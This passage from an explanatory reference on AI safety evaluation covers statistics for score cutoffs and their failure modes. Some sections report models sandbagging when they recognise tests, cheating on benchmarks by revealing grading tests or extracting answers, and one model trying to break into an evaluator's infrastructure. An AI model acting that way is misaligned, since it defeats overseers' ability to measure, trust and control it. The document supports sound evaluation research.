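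Sacchetto and Gasparini combine three blood measurements from 58 men with prostate cancer and 170 without it. Assuming normal distributions, they find that the best weighted sum of the measurements performs worse than the joint likelihood ratio. The sum varies much less among the men with cancer, so its likelihood ratio is highest at intermediate values. Their fitted distributions imply that the ratio peaks at 3.2 when the sum is 1.90, then falls to 1.0 at 2.5. Men with sums of 2.5 or more are therefore no more likely to have cancer than the average man in the study.

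### What the repairs cost

Each repair requires more data than a single cutoff does. In Example B, a sample of 50 dangerous and 950 safe models would contain, on average, only 2.4 dangerous and 9 safe models below the lower cutoff, so the case for restricting that region would depend on two or three models. Estimating a joint likelihood ratio requires enough dangerous and safe models for every combination of measurements, and the number of combinations grows quickly as measurements are added. Sacchetto and Gasparini make this manageable by assuming that the measurements are independent within each group, which they admit is often unrealistic.

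A more flexible rule also makes weak scores look better than they are. In simulations, Martínez-Camblor and colleagues found that the curve for two cutoffs overstates the value of a score with little or no power to discriminate. A regulator who searches many pairs of cutoffs will usually find one that seems to work, even if only by chance. So if the area under the curve rises from 0.55 to 0.65 on the data used to choose the cutoffs, that is weak evidence that a second cutoff is worth having.

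Flexible rules are also harder to explain and defend. The voice study calls the regions produced by transforming a score a "black-box", because they can form a patchwork of intervals with no practical meaning. It favors choosing an understandable shape, such as a band, before looking for its best boundaries. A developer can easily understand why a high score led to restrictions, but may reasonably ask for more explanation if a low score did.

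If the analyst chooses a new pair of cutoffs for each false-alarm rate, the decisions can be inconsistent. Pérez-Fernández and colleagues point out that a case flagged at one false-alarm rate may be cleared at a higher one. For AI models, relaxing the limit on false alarms could then release a model that the stricter limit had restricted. A rule that uses the true likelihood ratio can't do this, because lowering the required ratio only adds scores to the restricted set. Analysts can impose the same consistency on estimated cutoffs, and the loss of accuracy may be small. For the liver cancer gene, it reduced the area under the curve from 0.765 to 0.762.

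The repairs also give developers new ways to avoid restrictions. Under a single cutoff, a developer can escape only by lowering the model's score. If the rule restricts models below a lower cutoff as well as above an upper one, a developer whose model scores just below the lower cutoff can escape by raising the score slightly. Restricting only the models within a band creates a worse incentive, because a developer can escape by raising the score above the band, which means making the model more capable if the score measures capability.

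This kind of response can remove the evidence that justified the repair. In the first constructed table of this reference, 2 of the 6 models that score six are dangerous, as is 1 of the 6 that score eight. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, restricting a group is worthwhile only when more than 20 percent of its models are dangerous, so the best rule restricts only the sixes. Suppose the developer of one dangerous model that scores six then trains it to score eight, and it remains dangerous. Now 2 of the 7 models that score eight are dangerous (29 percent), compared with 1 of the 5 that score six (20 percent). The regulator should now restrict the eights, and restricting the sixes is no better or worse than releasing them. After this one developer's change, the original rule releases the more dangerous group.

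## Why might an AI evaluation score break the condition?

An error that lowers every model's score by the same amount leaves the models in the same order, so the regulator only has to move the cutoff. Uneven errors are more serious because they can make the likelihood ratio fall as the score rises. This can happen when a test underestimates some dangerous models but no safe ones, or overestimates some safe models but no dangerous ones.

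In Example A, safe models' scores have a mean of 0, dangerous models' scores have a mean of 2, and the two spreads are equal. It is a convenient starting point because its ratio always rises. The variations below are all made up and assume that 5 percent of models are dangerous.

### Dangerous models that score too low

Evaluators can underestimate a model by giving it poor tools or too little time to reason. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the standard setup, the model scored 17.5 percent on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games at low reasoning effort and 62.7 percent at maximum effort. More effort didn't always help, since it scored 35.2 percent with reasoning effort set to "none". An evaluator who ran only the low-effort test might have ranked it below a much weaker model tested at its best. Models may also underperform when they recognise that they are being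 tested, and OpenAI lists this awareness as a limitation of its alignment evaluations of GPT-6 Astra.

Suppose 10 percent of dangerous models score exactly like safe ones, and the rest score as in Example A. The likelihood ratio becomes

L(*s*) = 0.1 + 0.9 exp(2*s* − 2).

This ratio still rises with the score, so the condition holds and a cutoff is still the best rule. But the ratio never falls below 0.1, so if the critical ratio *k* is below 0.1, no score is low enough to clear a model, and the best rule restricts every model. With 5 percent of models dangerous, that happens when a miss is more than 190 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 100 times as bad, *k* is 0.19 and the best cutoff moves from 0.17 to −0.15, which raises the false-alarm rate from 43 to 56 percent.

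The condition breaks only if the underestimated group scores lower than safe models. Suppose that group's scores have a mean of −1 instead, with a standard deviation of 1.

| Score | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio in Example A | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 1.0 | 7.4 |
| 10% of dangerous models score like safe ones | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 1.0 | 6.7 |
| 10% of dangerous models score lower than safe ones | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.92 | 6.7 |

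In the last row, the ratio falls until the score reaches −0.46, then rises. When *k* is 0.19, the best rule has two cutoffs and restricts models that score below −1.06 or above 0.04. It releases 37 percent of safe models. The best single cutoff restricts every model, because any cutoff that releases the models in the middle also releases the underestimated ones at the bottom.

The overall ratio is a weighted average of the ratios for each group of dangerous models, which explains why the last two rows differ. A group that scores like safe models has a ratio of 1 at every score, so it adds a constant to the average and can't make a rising ratio fall. A group that tends to score lower than safe models has a ratio that falls as the score rises. This makes the overall ratio fall at low scores, where the other dangerous models add little to the average because they almost never score that low.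 This might happen if some dangerous models refuse to attempt a simulated attack and score zero, while safe models try and complete a few steps. The models that refuse would still be dangerous because attackers could easily bypass the refusal.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model tests that can only underestimate. Each AI system has a true level of danger, and evaluators have tests for different levels. Tests for levels above the true one always fail. Tests at or below it detect the danger at a rate *r*(*u*), which can vary with the level *u*. The score is the highest level detected, so it gives a lower bound on the true level. The probability that a system at level *y* scores no higher than *s* is

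exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *s* to *y*.

This is the chance that the system gets past every test between *s* and its true level. In one illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the regulator wants to know about any system above 5. If tests are equally sensitive at every level, a system at level 10 has just under a 10 percent chance of never showing that it is above 5. If evaluators have few tests for levels above 6, the chance rises to about 40 percent.

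These misses don't break the condition by themselves. For a system at level 10 to score 5 or less, all the tests between 5 and 10 have to miss it. Its chances of each score are then the same as those of a system at level 5. The likelihood ratio for every score up to 5 is therefore the chance that all those tests miss. Only the more dangerous system can score above 5, so the ratio for those scores is infinite. With few hard tests, the ratio for low scores is about 0.4, and a regulator whose *k* is 0.19 could not clear a system on any score.

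This argument assumes that a test is equally sensitive for every system it applies to. Bova and colleagues note that dangerous capabilities may be harder to detect if AI systems have incentives to underperform. Suppose the detection rate is 0.5 at every level for a system whose true level is 5, but only 0.1 for one whose true level is 10 (constructed figures). The more dangerous system then scores 0 in 37 percent of evaluations, compared with 8 percent for the other. The ratio of the more dangerous system's likelihood to the other's is 4.5 at a score of 0 and falls to 0.12 by a score of 5, so a score of 0 is stronger evidence of the more dangerous system than any other score below the threshold.

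Better elicitation can restore the condition if it ensures that no group of dangerous models scores systematically lower than safe ones, even if it doesn't bring out every dangerous model's full ability. But each dangerous model that still scores like a safe one makes a low score less reassuring. Evaluators can try several setups and use the highest score, or remove obstacles that an attacker could also remove. In one set of tests that OpenAI describes, AISI switched off the filters that block cyber misuse and gave agents live internet access, to measure underlying ability in conditions closer to a human attacker's. This also gave the agents more ways to break the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while trying to get into the simulated network, and AISI thinks unclear instructions about using the internet may have contributed.

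### Safe models that score too high

A model can get a high score without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. NIST, the US standards agency, describes agents that fixed software bugs by searching a project's version history for information about its later state. It also reports that Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, found some agents looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked the site that hosted many of the benchmarks, performance dropped by about 15 percent.

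To see the effect on the ratio, suppose 10 percent of safe models in Example A have inflated scores with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. The dangerous models are unchanged, so

L(*s*) = exp(2*s* − 2) / (0.9 + 0.1 exp(4*s* − 8)).

The ratio rises to a peak of 12.3 near a score of 2.55, then falls to 1.3 at a score of 4 and 0.18 at 5. So a model that scores 5 is less likely to be dangerous than a model picked at random. When *k* is 1.9, the best rule restricts only models that score between 1.27 and 3.83.

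| Rule | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict above 1.27 | 77% | 19% | 0.298 |
| Restrict between 1.27 and 3.83 | 73% | 13% | 0.261 |

The first rule is the best possible cutoff, but its loss is 14 percent higher than the second rule's. Few regulators would want to use the second rule, because it releases the highest-scoring models on the assumption that their scores are false.

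The evidence suggests that some models' scores are inflated more than others'. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that on CheatBench, a benchmark that measures how often models take prohibited shortcuts, rates ranged from 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 percent for Grok. The tasks were chosen to study cheating, so these rates don't show how much cheating raised scores on other tests.

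Cheating would matter less if more dangerous models cheated more, because their scores would then rise the most. NIST cites research in which more capable models generally cheated more often on tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. But AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found no clear trend with capability in its cyber tests. Every model AISI checked attempted to cheat at least some of the time. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 percent of cases. AISI thinks the details of training shape this behaviour, not just capability. A regulator therefore can't assume that cheating leaves the models' scores in the same order.

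METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol and showed how much a score can depend on how evaluators treat cheating. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. In some tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

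| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Scored that way, GPT-5.6 was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Counting the cheating attempts as successes makes the estimate more than 20 times as high, so the model's rank depends on the scoring. Discarding those attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the estimates robust, and relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. Kinniment, Shetty and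 colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of a November METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that such capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

Counting every cheating attempt as a failure could also make a dangerous model look safer. A model that breaks rules to reach a goal might be more dangerous for that reason. When AISI accidentally gave one model an impossible task, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. Scoring that run as an ordinary failure would move the model towards the safe end of the scale, despite its worrying skills and behaviour. Recording cheating separately would avoid this.

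To restore the condition, evaluators need to find the false successes and replace them with real results. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them. It also uses an automated monitor, which can miss cases. Asking the models about their cheating doesn't work well, because they described it as wrong less than half the time. Once a reviewer finds a case, the evaluator can close the loophole and rerun the task to test whether the model would have succeeded without cheating, rather than assume the answer.

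A single cutoff may work well enough even if review misses some inflated scores. Suppose review corrects nine tenths of the inflated scores in the constructed example, so that 1 percent of safe models still have inflated scores, with a mean of 4. The ratio still peaks and then falls, but it stays above 1.9 until the score reaches 4.98. Only about 1 model in 600 scores higher, so a regulator with *k* at 1.9 loses almost nothing by using a single cutoff.

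### Scores that depend on the setup

A score that is accurate in one setting may be misleading in another. AI models usually run inside a *scaffold*, software that gives them tools, divides up tasks or passes results between several copies of a model. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models directly and through three scaffolds, collecting 60,112 scored responses. Its four benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

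Two of the scaffolds lowered average measured safety by less than one percentage point. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and combines the answers. Its effect on the sycophancy benchmark varied by model, lowering the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raising that of Llama 4 by 18.8. To stay ahead of Llama 4 under map-reduce, Opus would need to lead by more than 35.6 points when tested directly. A cutoff applied to the direct scores could therefore restrict the model that does better in the scaffold.

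At least part of the change came from the format of the questions. The map-reduce scaffold usually dropped the multiple-choice options when it split a question, so the copies of the model answered an open-ended question. In a separate experiment, Gringras compared the two formats on otherwise identical questions and found that scores differed by about 5 to 20 points on most benchmarks. The open-ended format gave higher safety scores for bias and sycophancy, but lower scores on a test of general knowledge. The two formats also used different grading methods, so Gringras attributes the gaps to measurement rather than a change in the models' underlying safety.

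Gringras also estimated the reliability of a single score combining the four benchmarks at 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. Gringras concludes that this result doesn't support using such a score to decide whether to deploy a model. The benchmarks cover everyday problems, not catastrophic ones, so the study's effect sizes may not carry over to tests of dangerous capabilities. Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, and calls for an independent replication.

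If models' setups vary for reasons unrelated to danger, the variation mostly adds noise. But if the setup affects both the score and the danger, pooling models with different setups can reverse the relation between score and danger. In this made-up table, developers release 100 models with open weights and 100 only to vetted users, and they keep most of their high-scoring models for vetted users.

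| Setting | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 24 of 80 dangerous (30%) | 10 of 20 dangerous (50%) |
| Vetted users | 1 of 20 dangerous (5%) | 8 of 80 dangerous (10%) |
| Both together | 25 of 100 dangerous (25%) | 18 of 100 dangerous (18%) |

Danger rises with the score in each setting, so the monotonicity condition holds in both. But among all 200 models, those with high scores are less likely to be dangerous. The likelihood ratio falls from 1.22 to 0.80 because a high score mostly indicates that a model is behind access controls. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the best single cutoff restricts all 200 models, for a loss of 157. Separate cutoffs for each setting would restrict every open-weight model and release every vetted one, for a loss of 102.

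Published results contain a hint of this pattern. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models for advice on behalf of people whose options are limited by war, poverty or legal status. Across all the models, those with higher overall scores tended to give safer advice. But Claude Opus 4.8 scored well above Claude Sonnet 4.6 on whether users could act on its advice (3.63 against 2.92 out of 5) and slightly below it on average safety (2.86 against 2.95). Two models are too few to establish a trend within a family, and the newer of the two proprietary GPT models did better than the older one on both measures.

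The mix of requests that models receive can also change which one ranks as safer. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 percent relied mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates. It proposes multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common those requests are in real use. In the paper's data, Claude 3 Haiku refused 80.6 percent of test requests about violence or extremism and 84.8 percent of those about sexual content. But sexual requests made up 5.93 percent of real use, compared with 0.79 percent for violence and extremism. Multiplying these figures gives an exposure of 0.90 percent for sexual content and 0.15 percent for violence and extremism, so sexual content has about six times the exposure despite its higher refusal rate. This measure estimates how often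 harmful requests might succeed, not how severe the harm would be. The ranking of two models could reverse in the same way if their users make different requests.

The most direct remedy is to test each model in the configuration its developer plans to release, and to set a separate cutoff for each setting where the danger differs. Gringras recommends testing every configuration. Where this is too expensive, a common setup at least removes differences that come from the test itself. ARC Prize uses its standard setup to compare developers' models on equal terms. It also tested GPT-6 Astra with features that OpenAI designed to preserve the model's reasoning and condense long conversations, which raised its best score from 62.7 to 99.9 percent. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result with labels. A regulator would have to choose between them before setting a cutoff, because a cutoff of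 80 percent would restrict the model under one setup but not the other.

### Scores that respond to the cutoff

Publishing a cutoff gives developers a reason to change their models' scores. The best cutoff in Example A is 1.32 when *k* is 1.9. Suppose developers adjust half the models that score between 1.32 and 2.32, safe and dangerous alike, so that they score between 1.22 and 1.32. If the adjustments change only the scores, the likelihood ratio in the lower band rises from 1.7 to 3.7. Just above the cutoff, it is still 1.9, because developers moved the same fraction of dangerous and safe models. The ratio now falls at the cutoff, and the hit rate drops from 75 to 56 percent.

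Lowering the cutoff to 1.22 would catch the adjusted models, but developers could adjust their models again. The same problem can arise with training compute if developers stop just short of a limit and improve their models in other ways. If the adjustments had made the models safe, however, the ratio just below the cutoff would have fallen instead, and releasing those models would be right. So a regulator has to ask whether developers can lower the score more easily than they can lower the danger. Yu and colleagues warn that fixed metrics encourage gaming, and that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm. Test questions that developers haven't seen make it harder to train a model to the test, but they don't help if the test measures the wrong thing.

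Developers can also choose which results to submit. In the earlier example with ten attempts at an attack, a rule that flagged four or more successes caught 62 percent of models with a true success rate of 40 percent and passed the other 38 percent. If the developer of such a model can run the whole test three times and submit the best result, the model passes 76 percent of the time. A model with a 10 percent success rate almost always passes either way. The likelihood ratio for a pass therefore rises from 0.39 to 0.76, which makes passing much weaker evidence of safety. The regulator can prevent this by fixing the number of attempts in advance and counting all of them, including any that the developer ran privately.

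In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask when a regulator can design rules that every compliant provider would choose to accept and every non-compliant one would choose to avoid. In their model, providers know more about their systems than the regulator does, and test results are subject to chance. A provider pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence that caps its price according to its test result. The regulator has to design the licences so that every compliant provider can expect to earn more than the fee and every non-compliant one can expect to earn less.

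A single noisy test can be enough to keep out a model that doesn't comply. Suppose a model complies if its success rate at an attack is below 10 percent. The provider pays a fee of 1 to enter, then earns 1.11 if the model fails one attempt at the attack and nothing if it succeeds. If the true success rate is 5 percent, the provider expects to earn about 1.05, so it enters. If the rate is 20 percent, it expects about 0.89, so it stays out. The regulator doesn't have to infer the true rate from the test result, because the provider already knows the rate and acts on it.

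The arrangement can fail if there are several requirements. Suppose a service must succeed at each of two attacks less than 10 percent of the time, and each test is one attempt at one of the attacks, chosen at random. One model succeeds at the first attack 16 percent of the time and the second 2 percent of the time, and another model has the opposite rates, so neither complies. But if a provider sends each request to one of the two models at random, its service succeeds at each attack 9 percent of the time and passes, even though neither model has improved.

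The regulator can't fix this by adjusting the licences. A provider's expected earnings from the mixture are the average of its expected earnings from the two models, so if neither model can earn back the fee, the mixture can't either. A single model with a 9 percent success rate on both attacks gives the same distribution of test results as the mixture, so a licence that keeps out the mixture also keeps out a provider with a compliant model.

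Singh and colleagues prove that suitable licences exist exactly when the set of non-compliant distributions of test results is closed and convex. Convexity means that any random mixture of non-compliant distributions is also non-compliant. A rule that one average success rate must stay below 10 percent meets this condition, because averaging two rates of at least 10 percent can't give a lower one. A checklist usually doesn't, because a mixture can pass every item even if each distribution in it fails one.

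A regulator could replace the checklist with a limit on the average success rate across both attacks, if that average tracks the harm. It could also count every mixture of non-compliant models as non-compliant, which stops the evasion but excludes some providers whose models meet the original requirements. Both approaches still depend on providers responding to expected profit. A developer that makes money from a dangerous model in ways the licence doesn't limit could decide the fee was worth paying.

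## How could the condition be checked with few models and no catastrophes?

An ROC curve compares the scores of dangerous models with those of safe ones, so an analyst can't draw one without knowing which models are which. For the worst harms, nobody knows which models are dangerous. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that no AI-enabled biological attack has happened yet, and that smart people still disagree about how much to worry. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that evaluators can't observe whether an amateur could build a bioweapon using AI, but can test whether a model helps an amateur pass a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen.

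Releasing models and waiting provides little evidence. A year without a disaster may mean that a model is safe, or only that nobody has seriously tried to misuse it. Models above the cutoff also stay restricted, so nobody learns whether they would have caused harm. Evidence is therefore missing at the high scores, where a few safe models with inflated results could break the condition.

### Labels that are sometimes wrong

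A regulator could use an imperfect substitute for the missing labels. Suppose it marks a share *a* of dangerous models as dangerous, and also a smaller share *b* of safe ones, and that these rates are the same at every score. If a share *q* of the models at some score are truly dangerous, the share marked as dangerous is

*b* + (*a* − *b*) × *q*.

This rises and falls with *q*, so the substitute dips wherever danger dips, and the errors only make the dip shallower. In this reference's first constructed table, 33 percent of the models that score six are dangerous, compared with 17 percent of those that score eight. With *a* at 80 percent and *b* at 20 percent, the labeled shares would be 40 and 30 percent.

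Errors that vary with the score are worse because they can hide a dip completely. Suppose the experts who label the models know each model's score and judge models that score eight more harshly. If they label 90 percent of the dangerous eights and 40 percent of the safe ones as dangerous, 48 percent of all the eights get a dangerous label, and danger seems to rise from six to eight.

Reports of real incidents are the most direct substitute, but their number depends on who could use a model and how many people did. If only vetted users can use the highest-scoring models, those models will cause few incidents, even if they would be the most dangerous on general release.

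Experts can judge a model before its release, and hiding its scores from them would prevent the problem described above, but they could still be wrong. In the laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), subject-matter experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27 percent of novices with access to language models would complete the core tasks, compared with 12 percent of those who had only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2 and 6.6 percent.

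Developers can also deliberately build dangerous models and test them. Kaur says laboratories routinely construct such reference models but almost never report how often an evaluation detects them. These models are reliably labelled as dangerous, but their scores may not be typical of dangerous models, because others may underperform when they recognise a test.

*Uplift trials* measure how much more people can do with a model than without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing people working alone, the model working alone, and people working with the model. The people working alone should have search engines and other ordinary tools. Otherwise, the measured uplift would include help that was already available. Assessors don't need to know which model a participant used, so their errors need not depend on that model's score.

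But for ethical reasons, these trials have to use harmless tasks in place of harmful ones. Vaccaro and colleagues propose accepting a substitute task only if it predicts performance on similar tasks, for example by explaining more than a quarter of the variation in new data. A task could pass that test and still rank the few most dangerous models in the wrong order.

Trials also take months, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting the uplift from new models by linear regression on their benchmark scores. But a linear prediction from a single benchmark can't show a dip in uplift, so it can't test the monotonicity condition.

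### Fitting the data with and without the condition

An analyst who has labels can next check whether the data become much less probable when the likelihood ratio cannot fall as the score rises. Hu, Yuan and colleagues (2022) give a method for medical tests in *Statistical inference for the two-sample problem under likelihood ratio ordering*. They write the logarithm of the ratio as a weighted sum of smooth curves, chosen so that the ratio never falls if the weights never fall from one curve to the next. They then find the weights that make the data most probable under this constraint, which gives estimated score distributions for healthy and diseased people.

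The check compares these estimates with the raw data. For each score, the analyst calculates the share of healthy people at or below it in the constrained fit and in the sample, then finds the largest gap across all scores. The analyst uses a *bootstrap* test to judge whether chance could explain this gap. The analyst generates many artificial samples from the constrained fit, repeats the fit on each one, and counts how often the largest gap is at least as big as the one in the real data. If this rarely happens, the condition probably fails.

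Without the smooth curves, the best fit under the condition is the concave hull of the raw ROC curve. For the radiologist's ratings discussed earlier, Tcheuko and Samuelson had to merge ten rating categories into six, which raised the area under the curve from 0.66 to 0.68. An unconstrained fit can match the sample exactly, so it always fits at least as well as the hull, and the check depends on how much better it fits.

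The first constructed table shows how small that difference can be. Suppose its 100 models are a sample from a larger population. The constrained fit pools the six models that score 6 with the six that score 8. Three of these 12 are dangerous, so the fit predicts 1.5 dangerous models at each score, while the table has 2 at 6 and 1 at 8. These data are only 1.25 times as probable under the unconstrained fit as under the constrained one. If both scores really carried a 25 percent chance of danger, 37 percent of samples with six models at each score would still have more dangerous models at 6 than at 8. The dip in danger between 6 and 8 changes the best rule, but a sample this small gives almost no evidence that the dip exists in the larger population.

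A check of the condition also needs the condition itself as its null hypothesis, the claim that a test tries to reject. Mösching and Dümbgen describe an earlier test by Carolan and Tebbs whose null hypothesis is that the two groups have the same distribution of scores and whose alternative is that the likelihood ratio rises. Rejecting that null would show that the score is related to danger, but it would not show that the ratio rises, because that is assumed from the start.

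### How many models would a check need?

Suppose an analyst wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the dip in the constructed table, using a one-sided test with a false alarm rate of at most 5 percent. By a standard formula for comparing two proportions, the analyst needs about 83 labelled models at each of the two scores, six and eight. Only 6 percent of models get each score, so the whole sample would need about 1,400 models. The imperfect labels described above shrink the dip to 40 against 30 percent, which raises the requirement to about 281 models at each score and 4,700 in total.

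Now suppose the analyst has a dozen labelled models, six at each of the two scores. This sample is unusually helpful because every model is at a score that matters for the dip. With so few models, Fisher's exact test, the usual choice, finds a dip only if the sample is very lopsided, such as four dangerous models among those scoring six and none among those scoring eight. It would detect the dip 4 percent of the time. Even if 80 percent of models scoring six were dangerous and 20 percent of those scoring eight, the test would miss the drop 44 percent of the time.

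Failing to reject the condition is therefore almost no evidence for it. The test fails to reject 96 percent of the time if the dip exists, and 99 percent of the time if a quarter of the models at each score are dangerous. The likelihood ratio is 0.97, so someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely before the test would barely change their mind. Models from the same developer also tend to resemble each other, so a dozen of them may provide less information than a dozen independent models.

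### From test scores to the laboratory

Hong and colleagues examined whether models that do well on biology tests help people do biology. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models from mid-2025 and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked without guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that represent the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers chose the models for their benchmark performance and had the safety classifiers switched off.

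The core sequence consisted of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with language models and five without them completed it. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with the models hindering people or more than doubling their success rate.

Some results suggested a smaller benefit. Of the participants with language models, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with language models also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that access made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range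 from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial was too small for the success rates it found. Its designers had assumed that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the other group would complete the core sequence. At the internet group's actual rate, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is more informative about very large effects, and the pooled estimate makes an average fivefold increase unlikely. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest uplift a safety study should be designed to detect.

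These results are hard to reconcile with the models' test scores. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that experts averaged 22 percent on portions of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions about laboratory work. The latest models scored 55 to 61 percent on their own, but novices using models scored only 28 percent. Novices therefore failed to benefit from much of the models' apparent ability even before any laboratory work. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask or may fail to recognise a wrong answer. They also found that both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

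None of this shows that the monotonicity condition fails. The trial compared having models with not having them, while the condition concerns higher and lower scores. If no model provides any uplift, danger stays the same as the score rises, which satisfies the condition. A more direct check would randomly assign novices to a lower-scoring or a higher-scoring model. If the two groups' true success rates were 5 and 10 percent, this check would need about 340 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Counting the steps each person completed, as Hong and colleagues also did, could reveal a difference with fewer people.

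The result may also be out of date. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) describe how SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the research organisation RAND analysed the trial's transcripts. The models often gave incorrect advice, so the novices' lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. If bad advice held the novices back, newer models with higher scores may provide more uplift, as the condition requires. But the accuracy of advice is only an indirect measure of success at the bench.

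### What a clean result proves

Evaluators often find no harmful behaviour at all, which may look like strong evidence of safety. Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security firm, calculates how strong it is. Suppose an unsafe model gives a harmful response to 0.1 percent of prompts and an acceptable one to 0.05 percent. With 520 prompts, the number in a widely used benchmark called AdvBench, the likelihood ratio for a result with no harms is

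(0.999 / 0.9995)^520 = 0.77.

Someone who started at even odds would still put the chance that the model was unsafe at about 44 percent. The next table gives Kaur's figures for other harm rates, with the acceptable model's rate always half the unsafe model's.

| Unsafe model's harm rate | Clean prompts needed to halve the odds | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold | Chance that the unsafe model passes 520 prompts |
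|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 59% |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 95% |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 99.5% |

A benchmark of 520 prompts can therefore give good evidence about harms that occur once in a hundred prompts, but very little about harms that occur once in ten thousand. Kaur doesn't claim to know which rate applies to catastrophic misuse.

The figures also assume that prompts are independent. Benchmarks often contain many variations on the same template, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. If each template has 25 variations with a correlation of 0.1, Kaur's correction reduces 520 prompts to the equivalent of about 153 independent ones, and the likelihood ratio rises to roughly 0.93. Even a perfect sample of test prompts would not measure how a model responds to requests that real attackers make but the benchmark leaves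 out.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, at the machine-learning conference ICML, 2026) treats whether a capability is absent as a one-sided test. The evaluator first sets a success rate that would be too high. The null hypothesis is that the model's true rate is at least that high, and the evaluator concludes that the capability is absent only if the results make this implausible. If the rate is set at 1 percent and the evaluator accepts a 5 percent chance of wrongly clearing a model, 299 attempts without a success are enough.

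They also propose a sequential version, which updates the likelihood ratio after every attempt and stops once the evidence is strong enough in either direction. It gives the same guarantees with up to 40 percent fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent. An evaluator who tests for several capabilities needs a further correction, because each test is another chance to clear a model wrongly. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tools to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities were based on too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims.

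A test in which every attack fails can also mean different things for different deployments. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an attack with four stages that an agent must complete in order. Evaluators start the agent at each stage ten times, and it fails every time. If the agent's success rate is the same at every stage, that rate could still be as high as 8.8 percent, at 97.5 percent confidence.

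Suppose the regulator will accept at most a 1 percent chance that the agent completes the whole attack. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and the record supports a limit of 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, any four successes are enough, and the limit is 10. Both limits assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed in deployment than in the test, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the test can't check this assumption.

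Clean results are evidence only about the lowest score. They can show how reassuring that score is, but determining whether a model with eight successes is more dangerous than one with six requires evidence about models that succeed.

### What banks do about the same problem

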